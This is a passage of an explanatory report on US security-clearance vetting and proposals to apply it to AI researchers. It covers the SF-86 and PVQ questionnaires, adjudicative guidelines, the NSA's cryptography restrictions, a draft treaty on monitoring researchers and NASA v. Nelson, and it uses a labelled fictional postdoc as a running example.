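# Security clearances for machine-learning researchers: due process, privacy and administrative cost

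## What a security clearance is and how one is granted

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The very large US system covers civil servants, members of the armed forces and employees of private contractors. Before deciding, an agency carries out a background investigation, in which it collects records, references and interviews about the person. If the clearance is granted, automated checks of the person's records continue for as long as it lasts. Most people who build advanced AI have never handled a classified document, but some officials and security researchers now want them to go through the same kind of vetting because a few might steal, leak or sabotage what they work on.

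*What to Expect When Being Processed* (2022), a Department of Energy guide for applicants, defines a clearance as an administrative determination that someone is eligible for access to classified information. Eligibility alone does not give access. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, the sponsoring agency must also grant the clearance, and the person must have a confirmed "need to know" the particular information. For example, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no need to know about spy satellites.

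### Levels of clearance

US presidents set the rules for classified information mostly by executive order. The current order is the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) was still applying in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026). It sets three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much harm officials could reasonably expect if the information got out. The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe that harm.

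The Department of Energy, which looks after nuclear weapons, calls its clearances L and Q instead. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an L corresponds to a Confidential or Secret clearance and a Q to Top Secret. The names differ because these clearances also cover nuclear material and Restricted Data, a special category of nuclear secrets. The match is imperfect because the department considers Restricted Data more sensitive than ordinary secrets and requires a Q to see even Secret Restricted Data.

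The clearance level determines how thorough the investigation is. Agencies are moving from five tiers of investigation to three, and the Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* matches the new tiers to clearance levels as follows.

| Clearance | Harm expected from disclosure | Energy Department counterpart | New investigation tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security | L | Moderate |
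| Secret | Serious damage | L | Moderate |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | Q | High |

"TS/SCI" refers to a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). SCI is divided into compartments, each with its own controls, which some Top Secret holders may access. It is not a clearance level above Top Secret.

### Sponsorship and need to know

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. An agency must first decide that a job requires access to classified information. The agency, or a contractor that already does classified work, then sponsors the person who will fill the job.

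President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), as amended, remains the basis of the clearance system. It requires agencies to keep the number of people eligible for access to classified information to the minimum their work requires, and it bars them from requesting more clearances than they need. Access ends when an employee no longer needs it. An agency's decision that an employee does not need access is conclusive, and the order's review procedures for people found untrustworthy do not apply to it.

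The number of government jobs that involve secrets determines how many people hold clearances. A scheme for AI researchers would have no equivalent set of jobs to start from, so someone would have to decide which researchers need approval, and for access to what, before any questionnaires went out.

### The steps of vetting

Walsh and colleagues divide the process into six steps, beginning with a conditional job offer and, if the job requires a clearance, sponsorship.

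The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about their life, from past addresses to foreign contacts, and usually gives fingerprints. A false or missing answer can be enough for a denial by itself, even if the truth would have done little harm. The current forms date back more than 30 years, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. In April 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the main investigating agency, began using a single form to replace them, at first only for people updating their answers. Agencies collected just over 300 of the new forms that quarter.

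The sponsoring agency then does an initial screening, reading the questionnaire and checking credit, identity, citizenship and federal law-enforcement databases. If it finds nothing alarming, it may let the person start work on the basis of a preliminary determination, or grant an interim clearance, which gives access to classified information before the investigation is finished. The council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY25-Q4 & FY26-Q1)* (2026) reports that about 80% of vetted workers across government need not wait for a final decision to start, though that figure includes many people who will never see classified information. The 1995 order's written rules for classified information are stricter. They allow temporary access only in exceptional circumstances and only to identified categories of information, and they end it at once if the final decision goes against the person.

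The background investigation is the longest phase. An investigator verifies the questionnaire, collects records and, for more sensitive jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them. According to Walsh and colleagues, DCSA carries out more than 95% of these investigations. Someone else then uses the investigator's file to decide whether to grant the clearance.

In adjudication, a trained official weighs the file against a common set of guidelines and grants or refuses eligibility. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) puts the agency's share of federal clearance decisions at 85%. Individual agencies can add requirements, such as a polygraph or a psychological examination, and one agency may accept a risk that another refuses. Applicants who are refused normally receive written reasons and can appeal.

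Finally, the successful applicant enters continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and other records replace the full reinvestigations that clearance holders used to undergo every five or ten years. DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Holders must also report certain changes in their lives and renew the questionnaire every five years. In mid-2026 the Performance Accountability Council reported that 78% of the whole vetted workforce was enrolled, and it does not plan to reach everyone until September 2028. Walsh and colleagues therefore overstate coverage when they write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now in the system. The people not yet enrolled are in less sensitive jobs; the council had already reported, in its *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), that the national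 security workforce was enrolled.

### The adjudicative guidelines and the standard of decision

Adjudicators across the government all use the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. Its 13 headings, lettered A to M, are allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, financial considerations, alcohol consumption, drug involvement and substance misuse, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling protected information, outside activities, and use of information technology. Each section states the concern, then lists facts that may disqualify someone and facts that may mitigate the concern. Under financial considerations, for example, debt counts against an applicant, but less so if a medical emergency caused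 it and the applicant is repaying it.

The adjudicator is supposed to judge the "whole person", weighing favourable facts along with unfavourable ones. The factors include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and how likely it is to happen again. Under the guidelines, the result is an "overall common sense judgment" with no points system, so two careful adjudicators could disagree about the same file.

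The standard for granting a clearance determines the outcome of close cases. An agency may grant eligibility only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with US interests, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Doubt therefore counts against the applicant, whereas in a criminal trial it helps the accused. An adjudicator can refuse a clearance because the file leaves a question open, without finding that the person has done anything wrong or even that they probably will. The Obama administration's order on classification has the opposite rule for documents, which officials must leave unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

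The standard makes some sense for clearances, because a leaked secret can be impossible to recover, while a rejected applicant loses access to something nobody had a right to. Under the 1995 order, no title, rank or contract entitles anyone to a clearance. The standard seems harder to justify when refusal would shut a person out of an ordinary profession.

Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues tell applicants in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* that no single issue is automatically disqualifying. This is mostly right as a description of how adjudicators are meant to think, but under SEAD 4 a single concern may be enough for refusal, even if it is old and not part of a pattern. Adjudicators can also use their judgement about past drug use, but a statute known as the Bond Amendment forbids agencies to clear anyone who is currently an unlawful user of a controlled substance, and this ban cannot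 be waived.

When a concern is real but manageable, the Security Executive Agent allows adjudicators to approve someone on conditions, such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. Approving authorities can also waive a serious problem if the benefit of approving the person clearly outweighs the security concern.

### Clearances, fitness checks and private vetting

Three kinds of vetting are easy to run together, because they draw on much the same facts about a person.

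A check of fitness for a job assesses whether someone's character and conduct are good enough for government work. The official term is "suitability" for most civil-service posts and "fitness" for contractors and some other groups. Many people pass such a check and never hold a clearance. Some of them work in "public trust" positions, which involve no secrets but where misconduct could damage government operations or public confidence. The 1995 order keeps decisions about clearances separate from decisions about employment, so an agency can consider someone employable and still refuse them access. However, someone whose job requires a clearance may lose the job if they lose the clearance.

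SEAD 4 also covers some people who handle no classified information. Adjudicators apply the same 13 guidelines and the same rule about doubt to people in "sensitive positions", which are jobs that by their nature would allow the holder to do material harm to national security. This is a good starting point for finding a precedent for vetting AI researchers, but the definition covers only positions "within or in support of an agency". A researcher does not fall under it merely because colleagues at the same company work on a government contract.

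In private vetting, a company decides for itself whom to hire and what to let them access. It may check references, criminal records or credit, within the limits of employment and privacy law, and may ask questions similar to the government's, but it cannot grant a clearance. SEAD 4 does not bind the company because the directive applies to executive-branch agencies. Even if a company copied the 13 guidelines word for word, it would not owe a rejected applicant any of the review that the 1995 order provides. If a government required companies to vet, it would have to write those protections separately.

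### Government secrets and private research

Security clearances exist because the government has secrets. Under the Obama administration's order, officials can classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and its disclosure must threaten damage that officials can describe. One category is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, so machine-learning work that a company does for the Defense Department can be classified. However, the order forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. The order leaves nuclear secrets to a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, but makes no similar exception for machine learning.

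Most machine-learning research is not classified. University groups publish it, and companies develop it with their own money and keep the valuable parts as trade secrets. A leading company's model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, may be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than many Secret documents. They are still the company's property, and the US government's interest in protecting them does not make them classified. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a June directive telling agencies to help guard advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries.

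The government controls classified information and decides who needs to know it, so an agency that revokes a person's clearance cuts them off from that information. A machine-learning researcher who fails an equivalent check can still read published papers, download open models and work for any employer that does not require the check. To keep that person away from dangerous work, a government would first have to define the work and then acquire the power to bar people from it. A company could bar them only from its own systems.

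Hannah Pruitt, a fictional example, is a US citizen and machine-learning postdoc. Her husband was born in China, and until recently she used cannabis, as her state's law allowed. She writes papers with co-authors in other countries and posts about AI under a pseudonym. Her university work is unclassified, so no agency has a reason to sponsor her, and she could not get a clearance today. An adjudicator with her file would probably start with foreign influence and drug involvement, consider her collaborations under outside activities, and perhaps ask under personal conduct whether somebody could use the pseudonymous account to pressure her.

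## Proposals to vet AI researchers and how many people they would reach

Proposals to vet AI researchers range from government help that companies can decline to a treaty under which US and Chinese officials would interview researchers about their work. Two proposals fall between these. One would adapt the clearance system for private companies, and the other is a possible rule that only cleared people may use AI to look for weaknesses in encryption.

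### Voluntary vetting with government help

The mildest form of vetting is already US policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about how military and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. President Trump issued it on 5 June, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical notice from the privacy group EPIC. Section 4(c) gives several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" measures such as sharing intelligence about threats, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

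The agencies therefore have to seek partnerships, but they don't have to offer vetting, and companies don't have to accept it. The clause leaves open which employees the agencies would help to vet, what they would check and who would make the decision. They could help by checking names against intelligence files or by briefing companies on how to screen applicants. The memorandum also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a researcher whom a company rejected after such a check could not use the memorandum to demand reasons. The only specific threat in the clause is "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a model on the answers of a better one. Outsiders can do that as ordinary customers, so vetting employees would do little to stop them.

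In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose adapting the government's clearance system for people at private companies who handle model weights, training data, proprietary code or new algorithmic techniques, with different levels of approval for different levels of access. Most of them work at RAND, the AI security company Irregular or other security and research organisations. Either the government could extend its own clearance process to researchers in sensitive roles, or investigators could use parts of that process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Companies would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly.

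Gekker and colleagues argue that ordinary commercial checks, which typically cover criminal records and past employment, miss what a foreign intelligence service would exploit. They cite North Korean operatives who obtained US IT jobs using stolen identities and AI-generated images, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. These are quite different problems, because a company could catch an impostor by checking identities properly, without asking anyone about their debts or friends. The Google case is closer to what clearances are for, but Gekker and colleagues do not show that a background investigation would have identified the engineer as a risk beforehand.

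The paper ranks its version of background checks tenth among AI security projects for cost-effectiveness. The ranking began with five interviews, which helped to produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts scored the effort that each project would take, and researchers counted how many existing efforts already had the same aim. The team combined the results in a formula:

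cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Before averaging the importance ratings, the team converted the five possible scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. Background checks averaged 24.2. Since every rating below 5 counts for between −10 and 10, between about 16% and 31% of the raters must have given background checks a 5, which is at most four of the 14 people at the workshop. The experts also disagreed more about background checks than about the average project.

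Background checks actually came eleventh, with a cost-effectiveness score of 0.48, compared with 2.29 for the top project, a public hub of security resources. Gekker and colleagues explain that they merged some overlapping projects and added the next one down to keep the list balanced. Background checks were not in the top ten for importance. The ranking is evidence that some well-placed people think the idea is worth pursuing, but it is little evidence of whether vetting works. The formula counts only the effort of setting a project up as "cost", so it leaves out lost privacy and researchers wrongly turned away.

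The paper discloses its authors' commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessments to AI companies and governments, and whose researchers helped design the method. Another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The disclosure links these interests to recommendations on testing, auditing, standards and the oversight of agents, but not to background checks, so they are a weaker reason to doubt this proposal than some of the paper's others. RAND also had independent reviewers examine the paper and gave them the disclosure.

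Gekker and colleagues list what a successful vetting programme needs, including legal authority, trained security officers and protection for the proprietary information that companies share with the government. They warn that overly strict rules could slow research and put off talented people. Their proposal includes no way for a rejected researcher to see the evidence or appeal, which seems like an important omission.

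### Compulsory restrictions

In the same month as the memorandum, the Commerce Department issued a letter that cut foreign persons off from Anthropic's models, then withdrew it within weeks. In US export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident, or protected refugee or asylee. Such a restriction needs no background investigation because it sorts people by legal status, so it would exclude a trusted colleague on a work visa but allow access to a citizen who has large debts and secretly takes foreign money.

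The NSA is considering a rule closer to a true clearance requirement, according to a Reuters report republished by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters in December that the agency might require people in the AI industry to hold government clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. It was also considering whether to limit how commercial users could use AI in this area and require companies to show it any significant code-breaking results first. The NSA had already shared its proposed rules with companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, with Anthropic's pause dating from October.

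Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant the proposals as formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a firmer directive that would also cut academics off from AI tools for encryption research, but also says the NSA's legal authority is unclear. It is therefore uncertain whether the rules would reach universities.

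The missing legal details matter because officials could not normally classify mathematics that a company develops with its own money. The government could try to bring the work under contract, ask Congress for new powers, or rely on companies to go along with an informal request, as they did with the pause. A researcher excluded because of an informal request might have no government decision to appeal.

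OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended government control of code-breaking research, which he called a "huge national security issue", and described encryption as a special case. He said the government was right to decide how companies conduct this work and who sees the results. Clearances are one way to control that access, but his remarks do not quite endorse them. The argument for secrecy is stronger here than in most of machine learning. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption. If they can, one person could do immediate damage worldwide by leaking a working method, and nobody could undo the leak.

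Critics think the restrictions would hurt the United States more than its rivals. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the anonymous sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. This is a strong objection to stopping the research, but a weaker one to letting cleared people continue it, although clearances would also take time.

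In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that limiting who can look for weaknesses would leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. Castro points to the Clipper Chip of 1993, a government-backed encryption device for which officials would have held the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually dropped the plan. The episode is a good argument for letting people outside the government check its work, but a clearance rule would let the government decide who may do so.

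A clearance requirement would also heavily affect foreign staff, since clearances normally go to citizens. According to the Reuters report in Geo News, US companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve key research for American employees. One source said the government could classify the work of some cryptographers from other countries, who would then be unable to read their own work.

### Monitoring researchers under an international halt

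The widest proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. It would stop much of the research and halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, until developers could build them safely. Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the will to sign it.

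The treaty would mainly control computing power. It would ban most new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. It would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip.

Scher and colleagues argue for watching people as well as chips because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on chips useless. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the results of a 10²⁴ FLOP run with only 10²² FLOP after a little over four years. By then, a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as capable as those at today's limit. Some advances come faster. The transformer, the design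 behind current language models, provided about two years' worth of progress by itself.

The research behind such advances often needs little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had come up with around half of them using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. At the prices the paper gives, eight H100s would have cost about $250,000 in 2025, which is a lot for a hobbyist but affordable for many companies and university departments. The draft treaty would let people own twice as many chips without monitoring. Inspectors who watched only the chips could miss much of the research that the treaty is meant to stop.

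The same paper offers a counterargument. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need big clusters to test their ideas, and inspectors could detect those clusters. This helps only as long as AI development continues along its present lines. Scher and colleagues worry that work on a different route to machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers using ordinary hardware, in which case inspectors might have only the people to watch.

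One proposed treaty would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in fields close to the banned work and penalise anyone who did that work. Officials from the United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in related fields, and would track where they were employed. The researcher's home country could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. An American scientist might therefore have to answer questions from Chinese officials, which no ordinary clearance requires.

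A clearance adjudicator tries to predict whether a person will do harm, whereas the treaty's interviewers would ask whether someone had already broken a rule. Under the treaty, a researcher would not need a clean financial history or state approval before starting permitted work. The methods overlap, though. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance, including software that monitors employees' computers, sting operations, and "polygraphs and lie detection". Lie detection comes seventh in a group of eight that Scher sorts by priority, well below whistleblowers and interviews. Scher acknowledges that polygraph screening is scientifically unproven, but suggests funding better lie detection and using it as an additional layer in interviews. The 28 methods are candidates for further study, and Scher expects that some may prove undesirable.

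Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system for tracking researchers, but argue that continuing to build superintelligence is more likely to lead to tyranny, because whoever controlled it might have unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their argument may persuade readers who share their view of the danger, but it gives those who think superintelligence is distant or manageable little reason to accept the monitoring.

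Automation is a more practical difficulty. Watching researchers works best while humans with rare skills do the research, and Scher expects AI systems to take over much or all of it, perhaps before any treaty takes effect. Copies of an AI system are harder to find than people, but intensive monitoring of software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

### How many people are involved

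Scher and colleagues think tracking people may be feasible because so few can advance the most capable AI. In their notes to the treaty, they estimate the worldwide size of several groups.

| Group | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to building the most advanced models | Hundreds | Common belief, plus one executive's guess of fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models, rounded up |
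| People attending top AI conferences | About 70,000 | No breakdown given |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts at ten companies, totalling 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of AI platforms, online students and software developers |

These figures are rough. Scher and colleagues reached 5,000 by adding up the people credited on models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers, which gave 2,708, and then nearly doubling that total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that do not publish enough detail. The American companies' lists account for 2,164 of the names, or about 80%, though some of those people work outside the United States. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies have probably hired more people since. The lists also leave out uncredited employees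 who may have access to model weights, such as some security and data-centre staff.

The conference figure is harder to interpret. It may count someone who attends two conferences twice, and it includes students, recruiters and people whose work has nothing to do with the most advanced models. It also leaves out the many capable researchers who don't attend. Even so, Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter, so 70,000 is a plausible figure for a scheme that reaches well beyond the leading companies.

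The calculations below use two cases based on these estimates. The narrow case is 5,000 people, the technical staff of leading AI companies. It roughly fits the proposal by Gekker and colleagues, although a company that vetted only people with access to its weights could cover far fewer. The broad case is 70,000 people, for a scheme that also includes universities and smaller companies, as the treaty might. Both numbers are worldwide, so they probably overstate how many people a purely American scheme would cover, especially in the broad case. The NSA's cryptography rule fits neither case, since nobody has said how many people it would cover.

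Hannah Pruitt, the postdoc with the Chinese-born husband, is outside the narrow case because she works at a university. She presents her papers at the big conferences, so she is in the broad one.

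## What a background investigation collects

A background investigation starts with what applicants report about themselves. Clearance applicants usually fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the Office of Personnel Management's long questionnaire, last revised in OPM's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016). The White House budget office approved a single form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ), in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). DCSA began using the PVQ in April 2026, but the Performance Accountability Council does not plan to use it for all vetting until September 2027. An AI researcher who applied for a clearance today would almost certainly get the SF-86.

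OPM estimates that the SF-86 takes 150 minutes to complete. In *Guide to Completing the Vetting Questionnaire*, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues warn applicants that the form can take many hours, even if they have already gathered the information. Their warning seems more realistic, since applicants must account for ten years of addresses and jobs without a gap, including unpaid internships and cash-in-hand work.

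### Subjects and look-back periods

The table gives the main subjects on the SF-86, based on the form and a guide to common mistakes by DCSA (2021).

| Subject | What applicants report | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| Residences | Every address, with a witness for those in the last three years | 10 years |
| Education and work | Schools, jobs, unemployment and dismissals | 10 years |
| Relatives | Parents, siblings, children, step-relatives and in-laws, living or dead | No limit |
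| Foreign travel | All trips except official US government business | 7 years |
| Mental health | Hospital stays, court orders and certain diagnoses | Lifetime |
| Police record | Arrests, charges and convictions | 7 years; lifetime for felony charges and some other offences |
| Drugs | Illegal use, purchase or supply | 7 years; lifetime if the person held a clearance or certain public-safety jobs at the time |
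| Alcohol | Harm to work, relationships or finances; treatment | 7 years for harm; lifetime for treatment |
| Money | Bankruptcy, unpaid taxes and seriously late debts | 7 years; lifetime for gambling problems |
| Computer systems | Unauthorised access or damage | 7 years |
| Civil lawsuits | Public cases in which the applicant was a party | 10 years |
| Associations | Links to terrorism or violent attempts to overthrow the government | Lifetime |

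Some of these questions go well beyond an ordinary employment check. Applicants must report arrests even if a court dismissed the charge or sealed the record, with a narrow exception for some expunged federal drug convictions. They must list even relatives they have never met, and foreign relatives lead to further questions. Other sections are narrower than their titles suggest. The money section is mostly about financial trouble, so a researcher with millions of dollars in US shares and no late debts would have little to report. The associations section does not require applicants to list lawful political groups.

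The question about conferences abroad would be a particular nuisance for machine-learning researchers. Applicants must list every conference, seminar or meeting they attended outside the United States in the last seven years, unless they went on official government business, and explain any later contact with foreigners they met there. A researcher who attends two conferences abroad each year would have to list 14 events and explain perhaps dozens of contacts.

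The PVQ shortens some of these periods. ClearanceJobs reports that the questionnaire goes back five years for debts more than 120 days late and for most questions about drugs other than cannabis. ClearanceJobs' *Drug Use and Involvement Excluding Marijuana in the New Security Clearance Application* (2024) points out the odd result that, under the new limits, someone who took ecstasy once, 20 years ago, while working as a police officer must report it, but an officer who sold drugs six years ago and then stopped need not.

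### Releases and penalties

Applicants also sign releases that let investigators collect records about them. On the SF-86, the general release covers schools, employers, landlords, police, credit bureaus and shops. By signing it, applicants tell record holders to hand over the records "regardless of any previous agreement to the contrary", and it lasts as long as the person works in a sensitive position requiring a clearance. The release also covers publicly available social media, but applicants do not have to provide passwords or log in to private accounts. A separate release covers credit reports, and applicants who report a mental-health matter sign a third for their doctors.

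Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, knowingly falsifying or concealing a material fact on the form is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. This does not cover honest mistakes, such as a wrong moving date. The statute applies to matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, so it would not normally cover a lie on a company's own questionnaire. But if the government collected or relied on the answers, as it might under a compulsory scheme, a researcher could be prosecuted for hiding something that would not have disqualified them.

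### Drugs and mental health

Hannah Pruitt, the fictional postdoc who recently used cannabis, would have to answer yes to two drug questions on the SF-86, one about illegal use in the last seven years and one about buying, receiving or handling illegal drugs. Under OPM's instructions, federal law applies even where a state allows the drug, so her purchases from a licensed shop count. She would also have to say whether she intended to use cannabis again.

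OPM promises applicants that truthful answers about drugs will not be used as evidence against them in a criminal case, though an adjudicator can still use them to refuse a clearance. A private company that copied the question could not make the same promise, because it does not control prosecutors.

The PVQ covers cannabis separately from other drugs, which OPM attributed to "changing societal norms". It starts with use in the last 90 days, then covers earlier use. John Berry, a clearance lawyer, told Federal News Network that the Defense Department would probably be fairly lenient, but he doubted that intelligence agencies would overlook older use, since their polygraph examiners would ask about it anyway.

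In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to speed up moving marijuana from Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drugs, to Schedule III. This would not help Hannah much. Rescheduling does not legalise recreational use, because people generally need a prescription to possess a Schedule III drug lawfully. A medical patient might have a better argument than Hannah, who used cannabis for pleasure. If she kept using it, the ban on clearing current unlawful users would still apply to her.

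In 2021 the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that past recreational marijuana use could be relevant but should not decide a case by itself. Walsh and colleagues tell applicants that adjudicators consider whether someone intends to use it again, so Hannah's best answer, if true, is that she has stopped for good.

Suppose Hannah also sees a therapist for anxiety. Before 2016 she would probably have had to report it, because the form asked about visits to any mental-health professional in the last seven years, with a few exceptions, as ClearanceJobs' *Some Employers Using Outdated Mental Health Questionnaires* (2023) recalls. The current SF-86 instead covers five matters:

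- a legal finding of mental incompetence
- a court order to consult a mental-health professional
- a stay in hospital for a mental-health condition
- a diagnosis of psychotic, schizophrenic, schizoaffective, delusional, bipolar, borderline personality or antisocial personality disorder
- any other condition that the applicant thinks substantially harms their judgement, reliability or trustworthiness

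Hannah could therefore answer no to all five, unless she thought her anxiety was that serious. If she had spent a week in hospital with depression at 19, she would have to report it on the SF-86 however long ago it was. The PVQ limits many of its health questions to the last five years, so she might not have to report it there.

If she reported the hospital stay, she would sign a release allowing an investigator to ask her doctor whether she had a condition that could impair her judgement, reliability or trustworthiness. The release lasts at most a year. Once the government has the doctor's answer, the HIPAA Privacy Rule no longer protects it.

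Few people lose a clearance over their mental health alone. *SF-86 Section 21* (Jones) gives DCSA figures for about 7.7 million adjudicative actions from roughly 2012 to 2023. Psychological conditions came up in 142,336 of them, and 178 of those, or about one in 800, ended in denial or revocation on psychological grounds alone. Another 1,165 people were denied a clearance or lost one over psychological conditions combined with other problems. *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows* (Winkie, 2023) also treats the fear of losing a clearance over mental health as a myth.

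These figures are reassuring for applicants, but they leave out people who avoided treatment or never applied because they expected to be refused a clearance. Confusion about the rules may also have deterred people who had used marijuana, according to Federal News Network. AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, so deterring even a few good ones could matter more than one would expect from the number of formal refusals.

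### The blackmail argument

The best defence of such personal questions is that a foreign intelligence service can exploit secrets. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a page for job applicants, includes the risk of blackmail among the things vetting examines. Someone with a hidden gambling debt might hand over model weights to stop a blackmailer from telling their employer. If the employer already knows about the debt, the threat is much weaker. Debt also matters because a person who badly needs money may be easier to bribe, and disclosing the debt doesn't change that.

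This argument works well for some secrets and poorly for others. A researcher who tells an investigator about an affair may still be desperate to hide it from their spouse. In other cases the vetting creates the leverage. Few people could be blackmailed over an old hospital stay unless they feared they would lose their job if it were revealed, and a question about it on a security form might give them that fear. Adjudicators can reduce the problem by treating disclosed facts leniently, as they appear to do with mental health, but this works only if applicants expect that leniency.

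### Interviews and people who never applied

Investigators check the applicant's answers with people who know them. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, they may contact friends, colleagues, landlords, relatives and neighbours to confirm where the applicant lived or worked and to ask about character and conduct. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Sources Your Key to a Speedy Background Investigation* (2019) adds roommates, teachers, classmates and former spouses. Under an older federal standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), investigators were to try, in reinvestigations, to interview supervisors or co-workers at every job lasting at least six months.

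In an interview, a neighbour might have to decide whether to mention loud arguments or frequent drinking. A former spouse may know about debts that nobody else does, but may also hold a grudge. Investigators are supposed to follow up damaging claims and ask who else could confirm them. Interviews can also reveal information about the applicant, because investigators may tell a source whom they are investigating and why. OPM warns that they may contact an applicant's current employer even if the applicant has asked them not to. A manager could then learn that a researcher has been quietly looking for another job.

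Investigations also collect information about people who have not applied for a clearance. Agencies may run record checks on an applicant's spouse or live-in partner and on their immediate family. A married applicant with two living parents, two parents-in-law and two siblings would list seven relatives. Three friends, two people to confirm addresses and three supervisors would bring the total to 15. At that rate, vetting the 5,000 people in the narrow case would produce about 75,000 entries about other people, and vetting the 70,000 in the broad case would produce just over a million. The number of individuals would be smaller because many researchers know one another, but most of the people listed would have had no say in being included.

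### NASA v. Nelson

It is unclear whether the US Constitution limits what the government may ask in a background investigation. The Supreme Court considered the question in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), a case brought by people much like those an AI vetting scheme would cover.

Robert Nelson and 27 colleagues, many of them scientists and engineers, worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA-owned laboratory in California that builds robotic spacecraft. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs the laboratory under contract and employed all 28. NASA classed their jobs as low-risk. They had joined without a government background investigation, although their work was often important. One was the lead troubleshooter for the Kepler space telescope.

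In 2004 President Bush ordered a common standard for federal identity cards, and the government then extended its basic employment checks to contractors with long-term access to its buildings. In 2007 the laboratory told its staff that anyone who had not completed the check by October would lose access and face dismissal by Caltech. The 28 employees sued that August.

The check was much lighter than an SF-86 investigation. Employees filled in a shorter form, SF-85, on which they had to report any illegal drug use in the past year and any treatment or counselling they had received for it. The government also sent a questionnaire, Form 42, to their references, former employers and landlords, asking whether they had any reason to question the employee's honesty and inviting adverse information about matters including finances, alcohol, drugs, and "mental or emotional stability".

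The employees objected mainly to the question about drug treatment and to the open-ended questions on Form 42. They argued that these questions violated a constitutional right to informational privacy, the right to keep personal facts from the government unless it has a good enough reason to collect them.

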